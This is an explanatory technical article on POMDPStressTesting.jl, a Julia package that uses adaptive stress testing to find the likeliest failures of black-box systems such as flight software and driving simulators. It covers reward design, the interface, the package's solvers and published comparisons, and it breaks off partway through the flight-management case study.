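# POMDPStressTesting.jl: Robert J. Moss's Julia package for finding likely failures in black-box systems

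## What problem does the package solve, and how does it turn the search for failures into a decision process?

POMDPStressTesting.jl is an open-source package for the Julia programming language that searches a simulation for the most likely ways an autonomous or safety-critical system could fail. Robert J. Moss of Stanford University wrote it and was already using it on aircraft software in 2020. The Journal of Open Source Software published his short paper on the package on 8 April 2021. Moss (2021) explains that engineers who find likely failures during development can address them before deployment.

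The package implements adaptive stress testing (AST). The user supplies a simulator containing the system under test, which is the software or controller being checked for failures, and defines the outcome that counts as a failure event. An algorithm then steers the simulator's random events, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's next step, towards that outcome while keeping to reasonably probable events.

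### Why random simulation falls short

The straightforward way to look for failures is Monte Carlo testing: run the simulator thousands of times, with random events drawn from realistic distributions, and note the runs that go wrong. This works badly on mature systems because they seldom fail. If a system fails once in a million runs, a tester who does 100,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures (author's calculation), and might then put the probability of failure at zero. Moss (2021) warns of this result in his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*.

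Failures are harder to find in long runs because a mid-air collision, for example, may require several bad events in a particular order, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Random sampling also does not optimise for failures, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, so a run that ended in a near miss has no influence on the next one.

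In formal verification, engineers build a mathematical model of the system and prove that a safety property holds in every case. Such a proof can establish that failures are absent, which black-box sampling generally cannot do. But formal verification requires knowledge of the system's internals and has to consider every possible execution, so it is hard to apply to large systems. AST scales better but does not provide such a proof.

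*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three possible tasks for a search for failures. Here, x denotes a whole sequence of random events in the environment, and p(x) denotes its probability, or its probability density where the events are continuous quantities such as wind speed.

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
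- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that make the system fail, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that the system fails when the events follow p.

The package performs most-likely failure analysis and, in the process, falsification. It does not estimate the probability of failure. Its search deliberately steers events towards failure, so the share of its runs that fail does not indicate how often the system would fail in service.

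The difference between any failure and a likely one matters in practice because some failure is nearly always possible in traffic. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment and causes a crash nobody could have avoided. A falsification tool may correctly return that scenario, but the engineer learns very little from it. Moss classifies three existing tools, S-TaLiRo, Breach and FalStar, as falsification tools.

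Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add a second reason to want the most likely failure, which is that its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. The bound applies only to individual sequences of events, so a system with very many unlikely ways to fail can still fail often.

Ritchie Lee and his co-workers developed the method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) first applied it to a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft, searching for likely paths to a near mid-air collision. Their search was significantly better than direct Monte Carlo at finding such events and at finding probable ones. Moss built on Lee's earlier Julia package, AdaptiveStressTesting.jl. His version follows the conventions of POMDPs.jl, a Julia interface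 that lets decision problems and solvers written by different people work together.

### The solver as adversary

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of choices. At each step, an agent observes the current state and picks an action. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms use repeated trials to find the choices that bring the largest expected total reward.

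In AST, the agent is the solver, an algorithm that acts as the system's adversary by choosing events that would otherwise be left to chance. The system under test, such as an autopilot, is part of the solver's environment and only reacts to those events, though a newcomer would probably expect it to be the agent.

The package's documentation, from Moss's research group, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), uses a toy case to illustrate the roles. In *Example Problem*, a walker moves along a line in random steps drawn from a standard normal distribution and fails if it leaves the region between −10 and +10.

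| Part of the MDP | In adaptive stress testing | In the walking example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The condition of the simulator, system and environment together | Where the walker is |
| Action | The random events of the next time step | The length and direction of the next step |
| Transition | The simulator advances and the system responds | The walker moves |
| Reward | A number built from the probability of the events, the failure event and the closeness to failure | Higher for probable steps that lead past the edge |
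| Discount factor | 1, so that late rewards count in full | 1 |

Many simulators do not reveal their state, so Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, define the state in AST as the list of all actions so far. This list identifies the simulator's state because replaying the same actions from the same starting point returns the simulator to that state. For the replay to work, each action must completely determine the outcome of its step. The action can be a seed for the simulator's random number generator or, in the package's other mode, the sampled values themselves.

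Once the solver has picked an action, the rest of the step is therefore deterministic. The probability p in the reward is the probability that the environment would have produced the same event on its own.

### A closed system in a partly open environment

In Moss's thesis, a black box is software that a tester can give inputs to and read outputs from without seeing what happens inside. A gray box is a simulation environment that exposes some further information, especially the probabilities of its random events.

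AST needs both an environment and a system because its reward uses information from each. To compute the reward, the solver needs the probability p of the latest events, a signal that the run has ended, a signal that a failure event has occurred, and the miss distance d, a user-defined number for how close the run came to a failure event. Moss and colleagues trace the probability and the end signal to the environment. The failure signal and the miss distance can both come from the system's output, such as the position of an aircraft or the shape of a predicted route, so the solver doesn't need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues tested their collision avoidance software this way, as a compiled program whose state was hidden.

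The environment cannot be closed to the same degree. Without p, a solver could still search for failures, but it could not tell how likely they were, and the task would be reduced to falsification. Moss and colleagues say that some problems may even require a white-box environment, where everything is visible. Koren and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, call the whole simulator a black box, but Moss's term "gray" is more exact because the simulator returns the same probability.

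A drawback of using p is that somebody has to supply it. Koren and colleagues list accurate models of every actor in the scenario among the method's requirements. If a user's wind model makes strong crosswinds too rare, the search will rank failures by the wrong probabilities without warning the user.

### The standard reward

The package's reference pages, SISL's *Library/Interface*, define the default reward in three cases:

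- R_E, if the run ends in a failure event (R_E is a bonus that the user can set, and its default is 0);
- −d, if the run ends without a failure event;
- log p, at every other step.

The miss distance guides the solver early in a search, before it has found a failure. Of two runs that end without a failure, the one that came closer to failing receives a smaller penalty at the end, which steers the solver toward failures. Lee and colleagues note that a tester with no sensible measure of closeness can use a large fixed penalty instead, but that a good measure can greatly speed up the search.

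The log p terms push the search towards likely failures. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, whereas the probability of a trajectory (the sequence of states and random events in one run) is a product of the probabilities at each step. Logarithms connect the two:

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ = log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

A logarithm always rises with its argument, so the largest sum belongs to the trajectory with the largest product.

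The argument assumes, as Lee and colleagues state, that the random events at different steps are independent given the state. They also appeal to the "convexity" of the logarithm at the last step, which looks like a slip. The logarithm is concave, and the argument requires only that it is increasing.

The same identity explains why the discount factor is 1. Most uses of reinforcement learning set it below 1, which shrinks later rewards a little more at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the log-likelihood of the twenty-first event would count for only 12 per cent of its value (author's calculation), so the solver could leave a very improbable gust until the end of the run with little penalty. The sum would also no longer equal the logarithm of the trajectory's probability. With a factor of 1, every event counts in full, and the total stays finite because each run stops after a finite number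 of steps.

All this ranks one failure against another, but whether a failure scores higher than a harmless run depends on R_E and the units of d. Suppose the log-likelihoods add up to −20 in a failing run and −12 in a harmless run with a miss distance of 0.5. With R_E at its default of 0, the failure scores −20 and the harmless run scores −12.5, so the harmless run ranks higher (author's calculation). An R_E of 100 raises the failure's score to +80.

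To avoid this, Lee and colleagues require the gap between R_E and −d to be "sufficiently large". Koren and colleagues build the gap into the formula by adding a fixed penalty for any run that ends without a failure. The penalty is 10,000 in their pole-balancing example and infinite for aircraft collision avoidance. The package's documented default has no such penalty, so users have to choose a bonus, or a scale for the miss distance, that has the same effect.

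### The episodic reward, and a trap in it

Some systems give no feedback along the way. Moss and colleagues wanted to test the part of an aircraft's flight management system that turns a complete flight plan into a predicted trajectory. They could have called it with partial plans, step by step, but each call was expensive and the partial results were unnecessary. They chose to collect the random events first, run the system once at the end, and give the whole reward there. The package offers this episodic reward as an option. With p now standing for the probability of the whole set of events, it is:

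- (log p − d) · R_E, if the run ends in a failure event;
- log p − d, if the run ends without one;
- 0 at every step before the end.

R_E is a multiplier here, set to 100 in the flight study, whereas in the standard reward it is the bonus for a failure. Multiplying by 100 gives a bonus only if the number in the bracket is positive, but log-likelihoods are usually negative.

In this example (author's calculation), log p is −14, which is about right for a walker who leaves the region in ten steps of length 1, and the miss distance stops at 0 once a failure occurs. Lee and colleagues define the miss distance for the standard reward in this way, so it is never negative. A failure then earns (−14 − 0) × 100 = −1,400, while a near miss with the same log-likelihood and d = 0.5 earns −14.5, so a solver that maximises this reward will steer away from failures.

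The solution is a miss distance that keeps falling by a large amount after the system has failed. In the example, it must drop below about −13.9 before the failure scores higher than the near miss. Setting R_E to 0 would not help, because every failure would then score exactly 0, regardless of its probability.

Moss and colleagues did use a suitable miss distance. They counted a failure when two measures of a turn's length differed by more than a fixed threshold, and they set the miss distance d to 100 times the logarithm of the threshold divided by the largest discrepancy in the trajectory. So d is zero at the threshold and negative beyond it. If the discrepancy is 2.7 times the threshold, d is about −100, and with log p at −14 the reward is roughly +8,600. A failure that only just crosses the threshold still gets about −1,400, so even this formula makes marginal failures unattractive (author's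 calculations).

The episodic reward also changes what the search looks for. Under the standard reward, Lee and colleagues explain, all failures are equally bad, and once the solver has found one, it optimizes only for likelihood. The episodic reward counts severity too, as Moss and colleagues intended, but gives it a lot of weight. With their scale of 100, doubling the discrepancy lowers d by 69, enough to offset a fall in likelihood of about thirty orders of magnitude (author's calculation). The search therefore favors severe failures, and the likelier ones among those equally severe, so its top result may not be the system's most likely failure.

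Moss and colleagues say that the episodic reward "may not be suitable for certain AST problem formulations". One example is a formulation whose miss distance stops at zero, where the standard reward is a better choice.

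## What must a user write, and what does a complete run look like?

A user must write one data structure and seven short functions that connect a simulator to the search. The package supplies the reward, the decision process and the solvers. Moss explains in his thesis that the system under test doesn't have to be written in Julia, because the functions can call C++, Python or MATLAB code or run a program from the command line.

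### The seven functions

The data structure, of type `GrayBox.Simulation`, holds whatever the simulation must keep between steps. In the walking example, Walk1D, it holds the walker's position, a clock, the distribution of the steps, the edge at 10 and a limit of 30 steps. All seven functions take this structure as an argument. By Julia convention, a function whose name ends in an exclamation mark may change its argument.

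The GrayBox functions handle the environment, and the BlackBox functions handle the system under test.

| Function | What it returns | In Walk1D |
|---|---|---|
| `GrayBox.environment` | The named distributions of the random events | One standard normal distribution, for the step |
| `GrayBox.transition!` | The log-likelihood of the latest random events, after moving the simulator forward one step | Adds the step to the position and returns its log-likelihood |
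| `BlackBox.initialize!` | Nothing (it resets the simulation) | Sets the position and the clock to 0 |
| `BlackBox.evaluate!` | Three values: the log-likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure event has occurred | Calls `transition!`, `distance` and `isevent` in turn |
| `BlackBox.distance` | The miss distance, a real number | The distance to the nearer edge, or 0 beyond it |
| `BlackBox.isevent` | True if a failure event has occurred | True at or beyond ±10 |
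| `BlackBox.isterminal` | True if the run has ended | True after a failure or after 30 steps |

A user could easily return the wrong value from `transition!`. The interface table in Moss's thesis lists the output as p, the transition probability, but his README for the package specifies the log-likelihood, and the reward function requires a logarithm. If a user returned raw probabilities by mistake, a gust with a probability of one in a million would score almost 0 and a near-certain one almost 1, a gap of 1 instead of about 14 (author's calculation). The search would hardly distinguish likely failures from very unlikely ones, and the user would see no error message.

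Users also have to enforce the division between gray and black boxes themselves. The BlackBox functions receive the same structure as the GrayBox ones, so a user could put the system's internals in that structure and read them in `distance`.

The same functions work for much larger simulators. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) implements them for a two-dimensional driving simulator where the random events are errors in what the vehicles sense. Its `transition!` applies the sampled errors, moves all the road users forward one step and returns the log-likelihood. A failure event is a collision, and the miss distance is the distance between the centre of the car under test and the centre of the other vehicle or pedestrian. A run ends at a collision, at the time limit or when both vehicles have left the frame. Because the miss distance is measured between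 centres, it is still above zero when two cars touch, but the standard reward ignores it once a failure has occurred.

### Seeds or sampled values

The user also decides what the solver controls. The package offers two types of action.

With `ASTSampleAction`, the solver picks the random values themselves. The package draws them from the distributions that `environment` returns and passes them to `transition!`, which only has to apply them. In Walk1D, an action of this type is a step such as +1.3.

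With `ASTSeedAction`, the solver picks a seed for the random-number generator. `transition!` then receives no values, so it has to draw its own random events, apply them and return their log-likelihood. Lee and colleagues introduced this kind of control with a tree search that needs access only to the simulator's random-number generator.

SISL's *Guide* recommends seeds when a user can't easily access the individual random values, and samples when the user has full access to the environment. A large existing simulator may draw random numbers in dozens of places, and setting one seed is much less work than rerouting every draw. The user still needs a probability model with seeds, because the simulator must report how likely its draws were.

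According to Moss, the advantage of sampling directly is finer control over the search. A solver that has done well with a step of 1.3 can sensibly try 1.4, because the two steps are similar. Seeds 7 and 8, however, may produce steps in opposite directions, so a solver's success with one seed doesn't help it predict how neighbouring seeds will do.

The choice affects the code because the sample versions of `transition!` and `evaluate!` take the sampled values as a second argument. The listing in Moss's 2021 paper has only the seed versions, while the Walk1D notebook uses the sample versions, so the two examples don't match.

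### How existing solvers can run on the problem

The package presents the problem in the form that POMDPs.jl prescribes, so it does not need its own version of every search algorithm. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only incomplete or noisy evidence of the state. The interface also covers ordinary MDPs. Egorov, Sunberg and colleagues (*POMDPs.jl*, 2017) designed it for people who define problems, people who write solvers and people who run experiments. According to its maintainers, the JuliaPOMDP community, POMDPs.jl contains only the interface, and the solvers come in other packages. The interface is essentially an agreed list of function names, so a solver that uses only those functions can work on any problem that provides the ones it needs.

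JuliaPOMDP's *Defining POMDPs* describes two ways to define a problem, explicit and generative. An explicit definition gives the probability of every next state, while a generative one needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. AST uses the generative form because nobody could write out the transition probabilities of an aircraft's software.

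The object that connects the user's functions to POMDPs.jl is called `ASTMDP`. The user builds it from the simulation structure, and it implements these functions of the interface:

- `initialstate` sets up the state at the start of a run.
- `gen` takes a state and an action and produces the next state and the reward.
- `reward` computes the reward from the log-likelihood, the miss distance, the failure signal and the end signal.
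- `isterminal` reports whether the run has ended.
- `discount` returns the discount factor, generally 1.

Suppose a solver tries a step of +1.3 in Walk1D. It calls `gen` with that action, the user's `evaluate!` moves the walker and returns its three values, and `reward` turns them into one number. The solver works with that number and the new state, so it needs no code specific to walkers or aircraft.

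The walker's position stays in the simulation structure and is not part of the new state. The example notebook for POMDPStressTesting prints one such state, which contains a time index, a link to the previous state, the latest action, an identifying hash, a reward value and a flag for the end of the run. A tree search that returns to an earlier point therefore has to restore the simulator as well, and SISL documents the function `go_to_state` for this.

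### From set-up to result

With the seven functions in place, a search takes a few lines:

```julia
mdp = ASTMDP{ASTSampleAction}(Walk1DSim())
mdp.params.debug = true              # keep statistics
planner = solve(MCTSPWSolver(n_iterations=1000), mdp)
trace = search!(planner)
playback(planner, trace, s -> s.x)   # print each position
print_metrics(planner)
```

Despite its name, `solve` only combines the solver with the problem and returns a planner. `search!` then runs the search and returns the best sequence of actions it found. `playback` replays that sequence from the start, and its optional last argument selects a quantity to print at each step, here the walker's position. `print_metrics` prints failure counts. The package can also store several of the best sequences (ten in the notebook), and `get_top_path` retrieves them for playback.

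In the notebook, Monte Carlo tree search found a walk that leaves the region in ten steps, through 0.02, 0.30, 1.50, 2.11, 2.95, 4.43, 6.80, 8.04, 9.18 and 10.49. The notebook then runs another solver, the cross-entropy method, on the same `ASTMDP` object with the same seven functions. It found a seven-step walk in the other direction, through −1.47, −2.88, −4.53, −6.00, −7.38, −8.64 and −10.00.

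The printed output doesn't include the likelihood of either walk, but the positions are enough to calculate it. A step of length z drawn from a standard normal distribution has a log-likelihood of −0.919 − z²/2, and the log-likelihood of a walk is the sum over its steps.

| Walk | Steps | Log-likelihood (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by tree search | 10 | −16.67 |
| Found by the cross-entropy method | 7 | −13.62 |
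| Best possible | 7 | −13.58 |

The same formula gives the best possible walk. For a fixed number of steps n, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the steps are equal, so the best total is −0.919n − 50/n. That is −13.85 for six steps, −13.58 for seven and −13.60 for eight. The cross-entropy walk is almost optimal, with steps between 1.26 and 1.65 where the ideal is 1.43. The tree-search walk covers only 0.30 in its first two steps and then needs an improbable step of 2.38.

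These totals are logarithms of probability densities, so they depend on the unit of length. If the unit were ten times as large, the steps would have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the edge would be at ±1. Each step's log-likelihood would rise by 2.30, so long walks would gain the most. The best failure would then be a walk of 30 equal steps, with a score of 39.8, but a harmless walk could score 40.7 with the default failure bonus of 0. In the original units, the best failure scores −13.58 and the best harmless walk only about −29 (author's calculations, counting every step's log-likelihood). The default bonus therefore works in Walk1D partly because of the chosen unit. Users whose random events are continuous have this additional reason to set a large bonus, and they should be cautious about comparing failures of different lengths.

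The printed final state also shows a difference between the code and its documentation. Its reward value, −1.7788, equals the log-likelihood of the walk's last step (author's calculation). Under the documented reward, the last step of a failing run earns only the bonus, which is 0 here, so the code seems to count that step's log-likelihood as well. This matters because no further reward accumulates in a terminal state, according to JuliaPOMDP's *API Documentation*, so the final event's log-likelihood must be counted on the last step or not at all. If it were not counted, the walk with the highest reward would be a single leap of 10, which has a log-likelihood of −50.9 but would earn a total reward of 0, more than any walk of several steps could earn (author's calculation).

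### What the printed failure rates count

The POMDPStressTesting notebook prints 510 failures out of 62,506 (0.82 per cent) after the tree search and 100,793 out of 840,947 (11.99 per cent) after the cross-entropy method. The second rate is about fifteen times the first, but this doesn't show that the cross-entropy method is fifteen times better at finding failures.

The totals of 62,506 and 840,947 appear to count evaluations, which are single steps in Walk1D, rather than whole walks. The tree search had only 1,000 iterations, far too few for 62,506 walks. Even 1,000 full-length walks would contain only 30,000 steps, and the total may be higher because the package repeats earlier steps when it restores the simulator. The second printout shows one failure for every 8.3 evaluations, or 12 per cent. Since the best walks need about seven steps to reach the edge, nearly every walk in the cross-entropy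 search may have ended in failure (author's calculation).

The second pair of totals probably includes the first. Both searches used the same `ASTMDP` object, which stores the statistics, and both printouts give 23 as the position of the first failure. The notebook also reruns the tree search between the two printouts to draw the search tree, so the second totals may include two tree searches. SISL documents a function, `reset_metrics!`, that clears the stored statistics, but the notebook doesn't call it. To compare solvers, a user would need to call it before each search or build a new `ASTMDP`, and give each solver the same number of evaluations.

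SISL's description of `print_metrics` includes a fourth figure, the highest log-likelihood among the failures, which is missing from the notebook's output. This figure is the most useful of the four for AST.

About one in ten random 30-step walks in Walk1D crosses ±10 (author's calculation), so plain Monte Carlo testing would find roughly 100 failures in 1,000 runs. Walk1D is a good way to learn the interface, but it doesn't test whether a solver can find rare events. Moving the edge to ±25 takes a change to one parameter, and fewer than one random walk in 100,000 would then fail (author's calculation).

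## How do the supplied solvers search, and how do they differ?

The package comes with five solvers. All of them run simulations and score the results with the same reward, and they differ mainly in what they carry over from earlier runs.

| Solver | Method | What it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| `MCTSPWSolver` | Monte Carlo tree search | A tree of the actions tried so far, with their average rewards |
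| `CEMSolver` | Cross-entropy method | A probability distribution over the random events |
| `TRPOSolver` | Trust region policy optimization | A neural network |
| `PPOSolver` | Proximal policy optimization | A neural network |
| `RandomSearchSolver` | Monte Carlo testing | Nothing |

### Monte Carlo tree search

SISL describes Monte Carlo tree search as the search algorithm of the standard AST formulation. `MCTSPWSolver` is a thin wrapper around the Julia package MCTS.jl.

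The root of the tree is the start of the simulation. Each branch is an action, meaning the random events of one time step, and each node is the state that a sequence of actions leads to. For every action a that the solver has tried in a state s, it stores the number of tries, N(s,a), and the average total reward that followed, Q(s,a). It also counts its visits to the state, N(s). One iteration has four stages:

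1. Selection: from the root, the solver repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s,a)), until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree as a new node.
3. Rollout: it continues the simulation from there to the end with random actions.
4. Backpropagation: it returns along the path and updates each average, adding (q − Q(s,a)) / N(s,a) to Q(s,a), where q is the total reward from that point on.

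The selection score adds two terms. Q is higher for actions that have done well, and the square-root term, scaled by the constant c, is a bonus that is larger for actions the solver has tried less often. With c = 10 and 100 visits to a state, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 10.7 and one tried 50 times gets 3.0. The solver picks the less-tried action of the two unless its average reward is at least 7.7 lower (author's calculation).

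A sensible value for c depends on the scale of the rewards. Moss and colleagues used c = 10 with their episodic reward, which can reach thousands for a severe failure. Over 5,000 iterations, the bonus for an action already tried can't exceed about 29 (author's calculation). Once such a search has found a severe failure, the bonus does almost nothing to send it back to other actions it has already tried.

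The random actions in a rollout follow the simulator's own probabilities because, as Lee and colleagues explain, picking seeds uniformly is the same as sampling from the environment's distributions. A rollout is therefore ordinary Monte Carlo testing from a chosen starting point. The best run in a search will often include a rollout, and the details of that run could be lost because the tree stores only averages, so Lee and colleagues record the best sequence separately. The package's rollout function also records its actions when it reaches full depth.

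### Progressive widening

The method above works for games such as Go, where a player has a limited number of moves. But a simulator accepts an enormous number of seeds, and a gust of wind can take any value in a continuous range. If the solver drew a new action at every visit, it would almost never repeat one, so each Q would be based on a single run.

Progressive widening limits the number of actions at each node. The solver adds a new one only when

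|A(s)| ≤ k·N(s)^α

where |A(s)| is the number of actions it has already tried in state s, and k and α are settings. Otherwise it has to choose among the existing actions by their selection scores. Moss and colleagues used k = 10 and α = 0.3. After 100 visits the limit is 10 × 100^0.3 ≈ 39.8, so the node has about 40 actions, with an average of 2.5 tries each. After 5,000 visits it has about 129 (author's calculations).

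Larger values of k and α widen the search, which makes it more likely to find a useful event but gives less information about each one. If the values are large enough, the limit has no effect. JuliaPOMDP's *Double Progressive Widening* lists the underlying solver's defaults as k = 10, α = 0.5 and 100 iterations. With these, each of the first 101 visits to a node adds a new action, so a search of 100 iterations would never repeat an action at the root (author's calculation), and its first step would be no better than random. The Walk1D notebook instead sets k = 1 and α = 0.5, which allows about 32 actions after 1,000 visits.

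### The changes for stress testing

In an ordinary decision process, the same action can lead to different next states, so tree search has to sample several of them. In AST, a seed completely determines the next state. Lee and colleagues had already used this property in their own tree search, and Moss and colleagues modified MCTS.jl to use it too. Their version stores the next state and reward the first time it tries a seed, then reuses them instead of sampling again. If the seed doesn't control all of the simulator's randomness, for example because some comes from the timing of parallel threads, the stored result is only one of several possible results, and a failure might not recur on playback.

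To suit the episodic reward, Moss and colleagues also changed the rollout so that it runs the system under test only once, at the end. Their search of 12-waypoint flight plans took 5,000 iterations and therefore 5,000 runs of the system. Running it after every waypoint would have taken up to 60,000 runs (author's calculation). However, the solver gets only one reward for all 12 choices, which doesn't directly show which of them mattered. The method also only suits systems that accept all their inputs in advance. A car's braking changes what happens at the next time step, so a driving simulation has to run the car throughout.

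The third change inserts the best action so far into the middle of each rollout, where all the other actions are random. Moss and colleagues credit this with finding failures sooner. But they compared tree search that used the insertion with random search that didn't, and reported no tree search without it, so their experiments don't isolate its effect. In their pseudocode, the insertion happens when half the maximum number of steps remains, so rollouts that start in the second half of a run don't include it.

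Reusing a good action can also narrow the search. An event that caused trouble once will turn up in many later rollouts, so the search may return many versions of one failure. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of their failures differed only slightly, which they attribute to the search exploiting failures it had already found. Users can choose whether to reuse actions. SISL documents a separate function, `rollout_end`, which runs the system only at the end of the rollout and can insert the best action at the start or midway.

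### The cross-entropy method

`CEMSolver`, an adaptation of Anthony Corso's package CrossEntropyMethod.jl, does not build a tree. It searches for a probability distribution that produces failures often. Moss sets out the basic algorithm in his thesis:

1. Choose a starting distribution for the random events, called the proposal distribution.
2. Draw a number of samples from it and score each one.
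3. Keep the samples with the best scores, called the elite samples.
4. Refit the distribution to the elite samples. For a normal distribution, this means taking their mean and their spread.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a single gust follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when the gust exceeds 4, which happens about once in 30,000 draws. The solver draws 1,000 gusts per round and keeps the 100 closest to failure. After one round, the proposal distribution has a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. After two rounds, it has a mean of 2.48 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The spread shrinks so quickly that the mean levels off at about 2.98 and the search stalls before it reaches a failure. If the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 2 instead, about 23 of the first 1,000 gusts exceed 4 (author's calculations). Moss names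 a wide enough starting distribution as one of the method's key assumptions.

Extreme events are more common in samples from the proposal than under the true distribution. To correct for this, the method weights each sample by its likelihood ratio, p(x)/g(x), where p is the true density and g is the proposal density. If the proposal has moved to a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a gust of 3 has a weight of 0.011 (author's calculation). The weighted share of failing samples estimates the true failure probability. The method was originally meant to produce this estimate, but the package does not report it.

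The method can also settle in a local minimum, a solution better than any nearby but worse than the best one elsewhere. (Optimisers conventionally minimise, so "minimum" here means the best score.) A normal distribution has only one peak, so if most of the elite samples in an early round of Walk1D happen to go left, the refitted distribution moves left and the solver soon stops drawing walks to the right. This does no harm when the two edges are equally far away, but if the right edge were closer, the solver would miss the more likely failure. Moss warns that the danger is greatest when the user can run the system only a few times. His thesis offers two variants, which he released in a separate package. One fits a fast approximate model to all the samples, including those the basic method discards. The other uses a mixture of several normal distributions, so it can follow more than one peak.

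Lee and colleagues object that the cross-entropy method ignores the sequential structure of the problem. If the first five steps of a run look promising, tree search can keep them and try different continuations, whereas the cross-entropy method draws the whole run again. The cross-entropy method is also useful only with sampled values, not seeds, because the average of two seeds is meaningless.

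### Training a neural network to choose the events

`TRPOSolver` and `PPOSolver` use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network, called a policy, that receives the current state and chooses the next random events. In the AST studies that used such networks, the network produced the mean of a normal distribution, and the solver drew the events from that distribution.

In each round of training, the solver runs a batch of simulations with the current policy and estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward it brought than the policy's average from that state. The solver then adjusts the network to make actions with a high advantage more likely.

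These estimates are noisy, and a large update based on a bad estimate can ruin the policy. The next batch then comes from the ruined policy, so training may not recover. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes this as a collapse in training. Both solvers limit each update to reduce this risk.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy and the new one. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, it is m²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.01 would let the mean move by at most 0.14σ in one update (author's calculation). According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), the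 policy generally improves with every such update.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) can limit each policy update in two ways. It can subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence between the old and new policies, so a large change has to bring a large gain. Or it can use clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio.

The network also needs informative input. An early AST network received the positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car, so the solver needed access to the simulator's internal variables. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network, which receives only its own previous action and keeps an internal summary of the run so far. POMDPStressTesting.jl's state doesn't contain the simulator's variables either, so its two network solvers may have less to learn from than one that receives positions and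 speeds.

### Random search as a baseline

`RandomSearchSolver` runs simulations with random actions and does not learn from them. It provides a baseline for checking whether another solver finds more failures, or more likely ones, on a given problem in the same number of system runs.

It can also be used to estimate how often the system fails in the simulated environment, though the documentation doesn't mention this. Because it draws events with their true probabilities, the share of whole runs that fail is a fair estimate of that rate, which isn't the case with the other solvers.

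### Evidence on which solver is better

The best-known comparisons of AST solvers predate the package. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), first presented at a conference in 2018, compared tree search with a network trained by TRPO. The system under test was a simple driving model approaching a pedestrian crossing. The solvers controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and any collision counted as a failure. Rewards closer to zero mean more likely events.

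| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m back | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search in all three scenarios, and used fewer simulator steps. Koren and colleagues say it needed less than 1 per cent of the steps, but their figures for the second scenario work out to 43 per cent (author's calculation).

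The step counts also measure different things. For tree search, Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps needed to find a collision by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. For deep learning, they counted the steps until training converged. Without the multiplication, tree search needed about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps (author's calculation), so in the second scenario it reached a collision far sooner, though not necessarily a likely one.

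Tree search was also handicapped because it chose seeds, while the network chose values directly. One seed set every pedestrian's movement and all the sensor errors together, so tree search could not remove small sensor errors that played no part in the collision. When Koren and colleagues rescored its runs with the sensor errors set to zero, the reward in the first scenario improved from −131 to −71, close to the network's −62. In POMDPStressTesting.jl, tree search can also choose values directly, which might remove part of this handicap.

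The results were more mixed in a follow-up by Koren and Kochenderfer, who ran the solvers from 32 starting conditions. Tree search found collisions from 21 of them, while two network solvers found collisions from 29 and 30. Each network solver's best collision was also more likely than tree search's best. But tree search's collisions had a higher average reward, at −193 against −230 and −236. These averages cover different starting conditions, so tree search's may be higher only because it missed the harder ones.

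Neither study tested the solvers in this package. Koren and colleagues built their deep learning solver with a different library, RLLAB, and used a separate implementation of tree search. The closest thing to a test of the package's solvers is the flight management study, in which Moss and colleagues compared tree search, the cross-entropy method and random search on one system, without TRPO or PPO. There appears to be no published benchmark of all five solvers. Moss's 2021 paper on the package doesn't include one, although he and his colleagues said in 2020 that they planned to add benchmark problems from the falsification literature.

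## What has the package found in practice, and is it still in use?

The package has found failures in one industrial system, which is part of an aircraft's flight management software. It has also found collisions in simulated driving. Its code has not changed since February 2024, and few people seem to use it now.

### The flight management study

In 2020, Moss and colleagues at Stanford, NASA Ames Research Center and GE searched for failures in the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. A flight management system guides an airliner along its planned route. Its trajectory predictor turns the flight plan into a precise path of straight lines and turning arcs, which the guidance software uses to command the autopilot.

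The solver placed 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and set the wind at each one. The direction and length of each leg came from normal distributions chosen by a domain expert, with an average leg of 50 nautical miles. The wind distributions came from weather observations.

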